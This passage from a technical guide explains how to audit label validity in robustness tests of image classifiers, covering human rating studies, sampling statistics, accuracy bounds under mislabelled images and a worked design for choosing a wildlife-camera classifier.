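| SemAdv (colour) | 14.2% | 0.92 | −1.06 | 89.1% |
| cAdv (colour) | 30.8% | 0.92 | −1.67 | 90.2% |
| NCF (colour) | 92.2% | 1.03 | −1.69 | 94.7% |
| DiffAttack (diffusion) | 45.2% | 1.00 | −1.39 | 88.7% |
| AdvPP (diffusion) | 8.1% | 0.59 | −0.52 | 29.5% |
| ACA (diffusion) | 42.8% | 0.72 | −1.16 | 61.4% |

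All six attacks made noticeable edits. Even for AdvPP, the gap between real and altered images was 1.1 points, more than five times the tolerance. A failed equivalence test doesn't by itself prove that two averages differ, but gaps this large leave little doubt. However, the participants knew to look for edits, and people who weren't looking might notice fewer.

GPT-4o reliably flagged images from four attacks but missed many of ACA's and most of AdvPP's, which were also the hardest for people to spot. It rated 96% of the real photographs as real. Using it to rate about 3,000 images cost roughly $5, compared with £215 for a study with people, so it could serve as a first screen for conspicuous edits.

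### A noticed edit can leave the label intact

SCOOTER's participants rated only how modified each image looked, not what it showed, so the study did not test the first condition of its own definition. Its results don't show whether any of the six attacks changed labels.

NCF, for example, gave a photograph of a green lizard an unrealistic red colour. The edit is obvious and the animal is still recognisably a lizard, but the ratings don't show whether people would still choose ImageNet's class "green lizard". ACA is more obviously at risk of changing the label, because it produced new pictures that only vaguely resembled the originals, often with the main object in an abstract form. A picture can also look realistic but no longer match its label, as with Sinvad's pictures of the wrong house numbers in 2022.

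In *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2019) altered the style or fine detail of generated pictures until a classifier failed. They asked workers separately to label the pictures and to judge whether they were real. The majority of workers still chose the intended label for 99.2% of the altered pictures. On the real-or-fake question, the two kinds of altered picture scored 74.3% and 70.8%, against 74.7% for unaltered generated pictures. The edits had little effect on either result, but only the label result supports using the pictures in a robustness test.

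### A procedure for a label audit

A label audit estimates how many images in a test no longer fit the label used to score them. These steps avoid the main faults of earlier studies:

1. Draw images at random from the finished test, after any automatic filter. Include images that the classifier got right, since it may have kept the old label on an image that now shows something else.
2. Show each altered image alone, without its original or its label. Set no time limit, unlike the 7,718-person corruption study, which measured recognition at a glance.
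3. Offer "another class" and "no class" as answers. With ten classes, the form can list all of them. With 1,000, it can list the original class among the classes most like it.
4. Mix in unaltered images as controls, and never show the same person both versions of an image.
5. Collect several answers per image, and decide beforehand how many must agree.
6. Publish the votes for every image, including those on which people disagreed.

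Unaltered control images separate the effect of the alteration from problems that were already there. When Dunn and colleagues asked five people to vote on generated pictures in 2020, the voters rejected more than a quarter of the pictures before any alteration. If an audit finds that 12% of altered images and 8% of controls don't fit their labels, the alteration accounts for about four percentage points. A designer needs that difference to judge whether the constraint works, but the full 12% will distort the classifier's score.

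Controls also reveal shifts in how people answer. In SCOOTER, participants in the AdvPP and ACA studies rated real photographs lower than those in the other four studies did, and spent longer on each image. Fazlija and colleagues suggest that the subtler edits made participants doubt the real photographs too.

*Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026) tested changes to the images in exercises that were meant to make AI models answer wrongly without affecting students. Each assessor saw only the original or the altered version of a question, without knowing which, so they couldn't compare the two. The researchers set the tolerated difference in advance. In a second check, people saw both versions and answered "same", "unsure" or "different". Of the "same" or "different" answers, 97.8% were "same", with a 95% interval of 95.3% to 99.0%. This figure leaves out the "unsure" answers, where label problems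 often lie.

The agreement threshold can change the result more than the images do. Suppose five people judge each of 300 altered images.

| Votes for the original class | Images |
|---|---|
| 5 | 240 |
| 4 | 30 |
| 3 | 11 |
| 2 | 7 |
| 1 or 0 | 12 |

If a simple majority is enough to keep a label, 19 images (6.3%) fail. If four votes are needed, 30 (10%) fail. Under the contest's rule, which requires a unanimous vote, 60 (20%) fail. A tester who chooses the rule after seeing the votes can report any of these failure rates.

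It is more informative to count an image as kept if at least four people choose the original class, as lost if at least four don't, and as disputed otherwise. In the example, 270 images are kept, 12 are lost and 18 are disputed. The share of bad labels ranges from 4% if all the disputed images are valid to 10% if none are. Riccio and Tonella left out images on which their two assessors disagreed, so their figures can't show such a range.

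### How the question affects the answer

Auditors can ask people to choose from a list, to confirm a suggested class or to name what they see.

| Format | Example | Main bias | Likely error in the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | "Which of these ten digits is it?" | People guess when they can't tell | Misses some lost labels |
| Yes or no | "Is this a goldfinch?" | The question suggests the answer | Misses some lost labels, especially between similar classes |
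| Free naming | "What is this?" | People use broad names or synonyms | Counts some valid labels as lost |

When people must choose a class for every image, guessing hides some lost labels, and it hides more when there are fewer classes. If 20% of the images are unrecognisable and people guess at random among ten classes, they pick the original class for a tenth of these images, so the measured rate of lost labels is 18%. With two classes, it is only 10%. Wrong guesses also make unrecognisable images look as if they had changed class. A "no class" option largely solves both problems if people feel free to use it.

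Yes-or-no questions are quick and work for any number of classes. But someone who says yes to "Is this a goldfinch?" might also have said yes to "Is this a canary?" A tester can measure this tendency by asking about a similar wrong class for some of the images. If people accept the wrong class 30% of the time, their yes answers are weak evidence of the exact species. Brown and colleagues' contest used a version of this safeguard by requiring judges to rule out the other class as well as confirm the first.

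Free naming gives people no hints, so a correct answer is strong evidence that the label still applies. But most people would call a goldfinch a bird, and someone then has to decide whether "bird" counts as correct. A test can combine free naming with a fixed list by asking people to name the object first and then choose from the task's classes. The first answer records what they saw without prompting, and the second matches it to a class.

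### How many images to check

An audit with no failures still leaves room for some. If a share $p$ of the test images have wrong labels, the chance that a random sample of 300 contains none is $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.99\%.$$

If people check 300 images and find no failures, the failure rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. For other sample sizes with no failures, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of images, so a limit of 0.1% requires checking about 3,000 images.

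If the audit finds $k$ failures in $n$ images, the observed rate is $\hat{p} = k/n$. The Wilson interval, a standard 95% confidence interval for a share, is

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

Of the 300 images, 12 lost their labels, a rate of 4% with an interval of about 2.3% to 6.9%. Halving the interval's width takes about four times as many images.

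More votes per image don't replace more images. Five votes on each of 300 images make 1,500 answers, but putting $n = 1{,}500$ into the formula would be wrong because votes on the same image aren't independent. The resulting interval, 3.1% to 5.1%, would be much too narrow. Versions of one photograph at different severities aren't independent either, so a tester should draw one version per photograph or treat the versions as a group. The interval accounts only for sampling error, not for mistakes by the judges.

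A single random sample may reveal little about the classifier's failures, where wrong labels tend to be concentrated. If the classifier fails on 10% of the test, a sample of 300 images contains about 30 failures. Finding no wrong labels among those 30 only shows that the rate of wrong labels among failures is below 9.5%. It is better to sample failures and successes separately and weight the two results by their shares of the test.

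Having people check the labels costs little. Participants in SCOOTER took 6 to 8 seconds per image on average and earned about £9 an hour. At those rates, five answers each for 300 altered images and 100 controls would cost £30 to £40, plus the cost of screening participants. Choosing a class from a long list would take longer.

### Classes that ordinary raters can't tell apart

Song and colleagues chose digits and the gender of faces partly because workers find these tasks easy, and Brown and colleagues chose birds and bicycles for a similar reason. Many tests are harder for people. ImageNet, for example, has separate classes for Norwich terriers and Norfolk terriers, which most people can't tell apart.

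Agreement doesn't show that raters are right. If 70% of people call a damselfly a dragonfly, a majority vote of five people will be wrong about 84% of the time, so adding raters makes the result worse. Even in the CIFAR-10 human study, with only ten everyday classes, the raters misclassified some unaltered images.

Poor raters can also make a harmful change look harmless. Suppose an alteration erases the difference between the two terriers in 10% of the photographs. Experts who label 95% of the originals correctly will have to guess on those images, so their accuracy falls by $0.1 \times (95 - 50) = 4.5$ points. People who were guessing from the start score 50% on both versions, so their results cannot reveal the damage.

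An auditor should check accuracy on the controls class by class before interpreting other results. If ordinary raters do badly on a class, the auditor can train them with reference photographs and test them again, or hire specialists. The auditor can also use broader classes, such as "terrier". The audit then shows only that the image still depicts a terrier, and the classifier's score should use the same broad class.

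Checking labels on medical images requires experts. Radiologists must judge whether a simulated scanner change has added or removed signs of pneumonia, and their limited time restricts the sample size. If they can judge only 60 X-rays and find no changed labels, the true rate of changed labels could still be almost 5%. Some diagnoses also rest on blood tests or the patient's history, so even an unaltered X-ray may not contain enough information to confirm its label. In that case, the radiologists' judgments of the unaltered controls would disagree with the recorded diagnoses.

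## Scoring a classifier when some test labels are wrong

Some test images remain mislabelled even after a careful label check. If testers can estimate how many, they can use simple algebra to find the range in which the classifier's true accuracy lies.

### How wrong labels change a score

Suppose a share $q$ of the test images no longer fit their labels, and call the rest sound. Let $a$ be the classifier's accuracy on the sound images, which is what the tester wants to know. Let $r$ be the share of mislabelled images for which the classifier still gives the old label. The test counts those answers as correct, so the measured accuracy is

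$$m = (1-q)\,a + q\,r,$$

and therefore

$$a = \frac{m - q\,r}{1-q}.$$

The score is right only if $r$ happens to equal $a$. It is too low if $r$ is smaller and too high if $r$ is larger. If the tester doesn't know $r$, setting it to 1 and then to 0 gives the lowest and highest possible values of $a$:

$$\frac{m-q}{1-q} \;\le\; a \;\le\; \frac{m}{1-q}.$$

A lower limit below 0 becomes 0, and an upper limit above 1 becomes 1. With a measured accuracy of 66% and $q = 0.2$, the true accuracy lies between 57.5% and 82.5%. The width of this range is $q/(1-q)$, or 25 points here and about 2 points when $q = 0.02$.

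In 1995, the economists Horowitz and Manski showed that a mean still has useful bounds when errors contaminate part of the data, as *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) explains. *Lee Bounds for Random Objects* (2026) restates their result for cases where only an upper limit on the contaminated share is known, which suits label audits. An audit that finds 12 bad images in 300 can't rule out a $q$ of 6.9%, so a cautious tester would use 6.9% in both formulas and get a range about 7 points wide.

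Bounds can be wrong if the assumptions behind them are wrong. *Weak Supervision Performance Evaluation via Partial Identification* (2023) calculated bounds for text classifiers without the true labels, using statistical models of the errors in rough labels. One such model gave a range of 42% to 90% for a classifier whose true accuracy was 76%. Another gave a range of 12% to 61% for a classifier whose true accuracy was also 76%, which is outside the range. Bounds can fail in the same way if an audit underestimates $q$.

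### When a worse classifier scores higher

Wrong labels can also put two classifiers in the wrong order, even when both classify the same images. In this example, $q = 0.2$:

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on sound images ($a$) | 80% | 75% |
| Old label given on mislabelled images ($r$) | 10% | 60% |
| Points from sound images | 64 | 60 |
| Points from mislabelled images | 2 | 12 |
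| Measured accuracy | 66% | 72% |

A is five points better on the images that count, but B scores six points higher because it often ignores a change of class. The order reverses whenever

$$q\,(r_B - r_A) > (1-q)\,(a_A - a_B),$$

which happens here once $q$ exceeds about 9%. The bounds would have warned the tester, since they run from 57.5% to 82.5% for A and from 65% to 90% for B. They overlap so much that the scores alone can't settle which classifier is better.

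*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) gives measured values of $r$ for ordinary photographs. Online workers agreed on a new label for 1,428 ImageNet test images, about 2.9% of those with a clear class. Across 34 networks, the share of these images given the old label ranged from 6.5% for ResNet-18 to 19.6% for NASNet-large. This 13-point gap in $r$ shifts the comparison by only 0.4 points at $q = 0.029$, which fits the finding that correcting the labels left the ranking largely unchanged. At $q = 0.2$, the same gap would shift it by 2.6 points. The values of $r$ may be somewhat biased because a ResNet-50 helped to find the errors and proposed the new labels, which could favour similar networks.

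Random label errors are less likely to change rankings. In a task with two classes, a classifier matches an incorrect test label exactly when it misclassifies the image, so $r = 1 - a$ if the label errors are unrelated to the images. With $q = 0.2$, classifiers with true accuracies of 80% and 75% would then score 68% and 65%. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) explains that such random errors preserve the expected order of classifiers.

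For more than two classes, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020) proved a more limited result in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*. They assumed that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the image's true class, and that the right label is the most common one in every class. Under these assumptions, a perfect classifier gets the highest possible score, $1 - q$. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the better of two imperfect classifiers will score higher.

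Altered images break these assumptions. Whether an alteration turns a 3 into an 8 depends on how that 3 was drawn, which also affects the classifier's answer. Lam and Stork (2003), in *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, worked out how many imperfectly labelled images are needed to estimate accuracy as precisely as one perfectly labelled image, assuming that the labeller and the classifier err independently. By the usual variance formula, a two-class test with 5% wrong labels and a classifier that is 80% accurate needs about 1.4 images for each perfectly labelled one. If the errors are related, extra images make the score more precise but don't remove its bias.

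### Why searched test sets are hard to compare

In a worst-case test, the search produces different images for each classifier, so each classifier has its own $q$. Suppose the search ends on a mislabelled image for 2% of the photographs when it attacks an ordinary network, and for 15% when it attacks a robust one. On the sound images, the ordinary network is right 60% of the time and the robust one 65%. If neither gives the old label on a mislabelled image, their scores are

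$$0.98 \times 60\% = 58.8\% \quad\text{and}\quad 0.85 \times 65\% \approx 55.3\%.$$

The robust network does better on correctly labeled images but gets the lower score. Differences like this are plausible, because attacks on robust networks change how people label the images more often than attacks on ordinary networks do.

When $r = 0$, the correction is $m/(1-q)$, the formula Bartoldson and colleagues used to correct their CIFAR-10 score. But corrected scores for two classifiers come from different images. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such scores can't settle which classifier is more robust, since one set of images may be harder. They check every classifier's images with the same models, which gives the scores a common reference, but those models may make more mistakes on one classifier's images than on another's.

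A tester can remove part of the problem by keeping only the photographs for which every classifier's altered version is sound. If the search spoils 20 of 1,000 photographs for one network and 150 for the other, with 10 in common, 840 remain, and both networks are scored on altered versions of those. The scores may still be too high, because a photograph that the search spoiled might also have a sound version that the network gets wrong. Searching the spoiled photographs again under a stricter constraint would show whether such versions exist.

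Another option is to search once against a single classifier and test every classifier on the resulting images, but that puts the chosen classifier at a disadvantage. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied the equivalent problem with text in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They used 18 language models in turn to filter easy questions out of four test sets, then compared all the models on the remaining questions. The ranking changed with the model used as the filter, and models did especially badly when they shared a base model with the filter. The filtering also kept too many questions on which human annotators disagreed, so the comparison depended heavily on the most doubtful labels.

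### Comparing the remedies

A shared image set, made without using any of the classifiers, gives them all the same $q$ and the same difficulty. It doesn't prevent a reversal like the one between A and B, which were tested on the same images. It also can't measure worst-case accuracy.

Removing bad images deals with the reversal directly by bringing $q$ close to zero. The tester has to remove the same images for every classifier. A checker that also rejects hard but valid images will make the scores too high.

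Rescoring with new labels keeps the images that now clearly show another class, so a classifier can get credit for recognizing that class. But many mislabeled images have no clear new label. Of the 2,916 ImageNet photographs whose labels failed the check by Northcutt and colleagues, workers agreed on a single new label for fewer than half. Another 597 showed both the old class and the proposed one, and for the rest the workers either disagreed or accepted neither.

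Replacement labels can be wrong too. Experts reviewed some of the same photographs and accepted the proposed replacement for 17.7% of them, compared with 24.7% for the online workers, and more often decided that neither label was right. The experts also found label problems in 16% of the photographs that the automatic search had not flagged, so a tester who checks only flagged photographs will underestimate $q$.

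The scoring rule also affects measured accuracy. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) rescored ImageNet-Hard, a collection of images that models tend to get wrong. A lenient rule, which accepts either the original label or a corrected one, raised the best model's accuracy by 10.5 points on a sample of 598 images. A strict rule accepts only classes that people found in the image. It changed the same model's accuracy from 64.3% to 65.3% on 4,767 images from the ImageNet half of the collection, a difference that could be due to chance. The two results come from different images, so the gap between them isn't due entirely to the rules. But a lenient rule can only raise scores, and it leaves the undeserved credit $qr$ in place.

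The rankings changed less than the scores. The rank correlation between the original and corrected orders was 0.90 on the sample, so about one in twenty pairs of models swapped places. Under the strict rule, models in the top ten moved by up to two places. A tester also needs a rule for pictures that contain several classes, which made up about 40% of the ImageNet photographs that Kisel and colleagues relabelled.

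*On Truthing Issues in Supervised Classification* (Su, 2024) recommends estimating accuracy from the probabilities of the possible labels, without choosing a final label for each doubtful image. Suppose the labellers' votes make "fox" 80% likely for each of ten images, and a classifier answers "fox" every time. Treating "fox" as the true label gives the classifier ten correct answers, but the expected number from the votes alone is eight. Su's method also uses the classifier's answers as evidence. It needs a good model of how often the labellers err, which an audit with reliable controls can help provide.

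Reporting bounds requires the fewest assumptions, but the bounds are often too wide to be useful unless people have already removed most of the bad images. These remedies therefore work best together. To compare classifiers, a tester can use the same test set for every classifier, remove the images that people reject, and report bounds for the ones they disagree on.

### A worked design for wildlife cameras

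Suppose a nature reserve is choosing between two classifiers, C and D, for photographs from its motion-triggered cameras. Each classifier labels a photograph as one of seven kinds of animal or as "no animal". The numbers in this example are invented, except those credited to a study.

The reserve faces no attacker, so it needs an average-case test under the conditions in which its cameras will operate, including new locations. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026) cites a classifier trained on photographs from the United States whose accuracy fell to 81.8% on Canadian photographs of the same species. Because cameras differ in lighting, angle and background, *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) used separate groups of cameras for training and testing. The reserve does the same, taking its test photographs from ten cameras that supplied no training images.

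Poor image quality can also cause failures. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026) examined 22 cameras at which a model did more than 5% worse after extra training on the camera's own pictures. At 16 of them, the main cause was poor image quality, such as blur, bad exposure or sensor noise. At the other six, the training and test pictures looked very different. Night photographs have their own benchmark, *SatoyamaCT* (2026), which covers infrared pictures of crop-damaging animals in Japan. The reserve chooses to simulate motion blur, night-time sensor noise, overexposure from the infrared flash, and fog.

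It then selects 1,000 photographs, 125 from each class. Equal numbers matter because a few wrong labels can make up a large share of the photographs labeled as a rare class. Suppose only 1% of the photographs showed wild boar, and 1% of the others were labeled "boar" by mistake. About half of the photographs labeled "boar" would then show something else, so a perfect classifier would appear to miss half the boars. With 125 boars in 1,000 photographs, it would appear to miss only about 7%. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, found in simulations that imperfect labels make many common measures depend on how rare a class is, including some that are supposed to be unaffected by rarity.

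Before making the test, the reserve runs a pilot to decide how strong each fault can be. It applies each fault at five strengths to 40 other photographs, which gives 800 images. One hundred people who know the local animals each judge one version of every photograph, so each image gets five answers. An image keeps its label if at least four of the five people choose the original class. The limit for each fault is the highest strength at which at least 38 of the 40 images keep their labels.

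| Fault | Strength 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 39 | 39 | 38 | 34 | 24 | 3 |
| Night noise | 40 | 39 | 39 | 38 | 32 | 4 |
| Flash overexposure | 39 | 38 | 35 | 28 | 18 | 2 |
| Fog | 39 | 39 | 38 | 33 | 22 | 3 |

A result of 38 out of 40 is compatible with a true rate as low as 84%, so the finished test still needs to be checked, even with the limits. To make that test, the reserve applies one fault to each of the 1,000 photographs, at a random permitted strength, and uses each fault on 250 of them. Both classifiers receive the same images.

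Five trained staff members then judge all 1,000 altered images, mixed with 200 unaltered photographs as controls. At roughly seven seconds per answer, the altered images take them about ten hours in total. They see each image alone because wildlife cameras often take several pictures in a row, and a ranger may have labelled a blurred frame "badger" because the next frame was clear. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of dental imaging studies, distinguishes a label's accuracy from its independence of the tested image. The ranger's label is accurate, but it doesn't show that anyone could recognise a badger in the blurred frame. The staff's options therefore include "animal, but can't tell which" and "no animal".

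Of the 1,000 altered images, 920 keep their labels, 50 (5%) lose them and 30 remain disputed. Of the 200 controls, 4 (2%) lose their labels. The simulated faults therefore account for about three percentage points of the loss rate among altered images.

Scored against the original labels on all 1,000 images, C gets 802 right and D gets 817. But D gives the old label on 35 of the 50 images that lost theirs, while C does so on only 5. On the images that kept their labels, the order reverses:

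| Fault | Images that kept their label | C correct | D correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 232 | 202 (87%) | 193 (83%) |
| Night noise | 238 | 216 (91%) | 203 (85%) |
| Flash overexposure | 218 | 163 (75%) | 181 (83%) |
| Fog | 232 | 201 (87%) | 187 (81%) |
| All | 920 | 782 (85.0%) | 764 (83.0%) |

C scores higher than D regardless of which disputed images are valid. C gives the original label for 15 of the 30 disputed images, and D does for 18. Depending on which of these images are valid, C's accuracy is between 83.6% and 85.2%, and D's is between 82.0% and 83.4%.

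C's lead could still be due to chance. If C alone is right on 60 of the 920 photographs and D alone on 42, the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.2 to 4.1 points. The true uncertainty is larger, because photographs from the same camera resemble one another and there are only ten cameras. The reserve should report that C is probably slightly better overall but clearly weaker on overexposed photographs. If animals often pass close to the flash, D may be the better choice. A new set of overexposed photographs would test that.

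### Choosing a test for a purpose

The reserve's design would be wrong for someone who faces an attacker or wants to discover unexpected faults.

| Purpose | Suitable test | How to protect the labels | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security guarantee | Worst-case test within a small bound, with a mathematical proof if possible | Have people look for label-changing images inside the bound without using the classifier | With a proof, that no permitted change alters the classifier's answer on the images covered |
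| Expected sensor faults | Average-case test with simulated faults and real photographs from new devices | Set strength limits in a pilot, then audit the finished test | Accuracy under the listed faults |
| Search for unknown failures | Search with an image generator or renderer | Have people check every reported failure | Examples of failures, but not how often they occur in use |
| Comparison of models | Shared image set made without the models being compared | Remove images that people reject and give bounds for disputed ones | A ranking for that set of images |

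Whatever the purpose, readers can judge a robustness score only if the report states:

- the intended use, and any likely changes that the test leaves out
- where the original images came from, and whether a classifier may have trained on them
- the constraint, with the exact limit for each kind of change
- whether the test is worst-case or average-case, and the search method and budget if there was a search
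- whether all classifiers received the same images, and whether any classifier or related model helped to select them
- who or what checked the labels, the question asked, the number of answers per image and the agreement rule
- the numbers of kept, lost and disputed labels, for altered images and for controls
- the scoring rule for pictures that show several classes
- accuracy on unaltered images, on all altered images and on the sound ones, with bounds and confidence intervals
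- separate results for each kind and strength of change
- where to find the images, the individual votes and the classifiers' answers, so that others can apply a different rule
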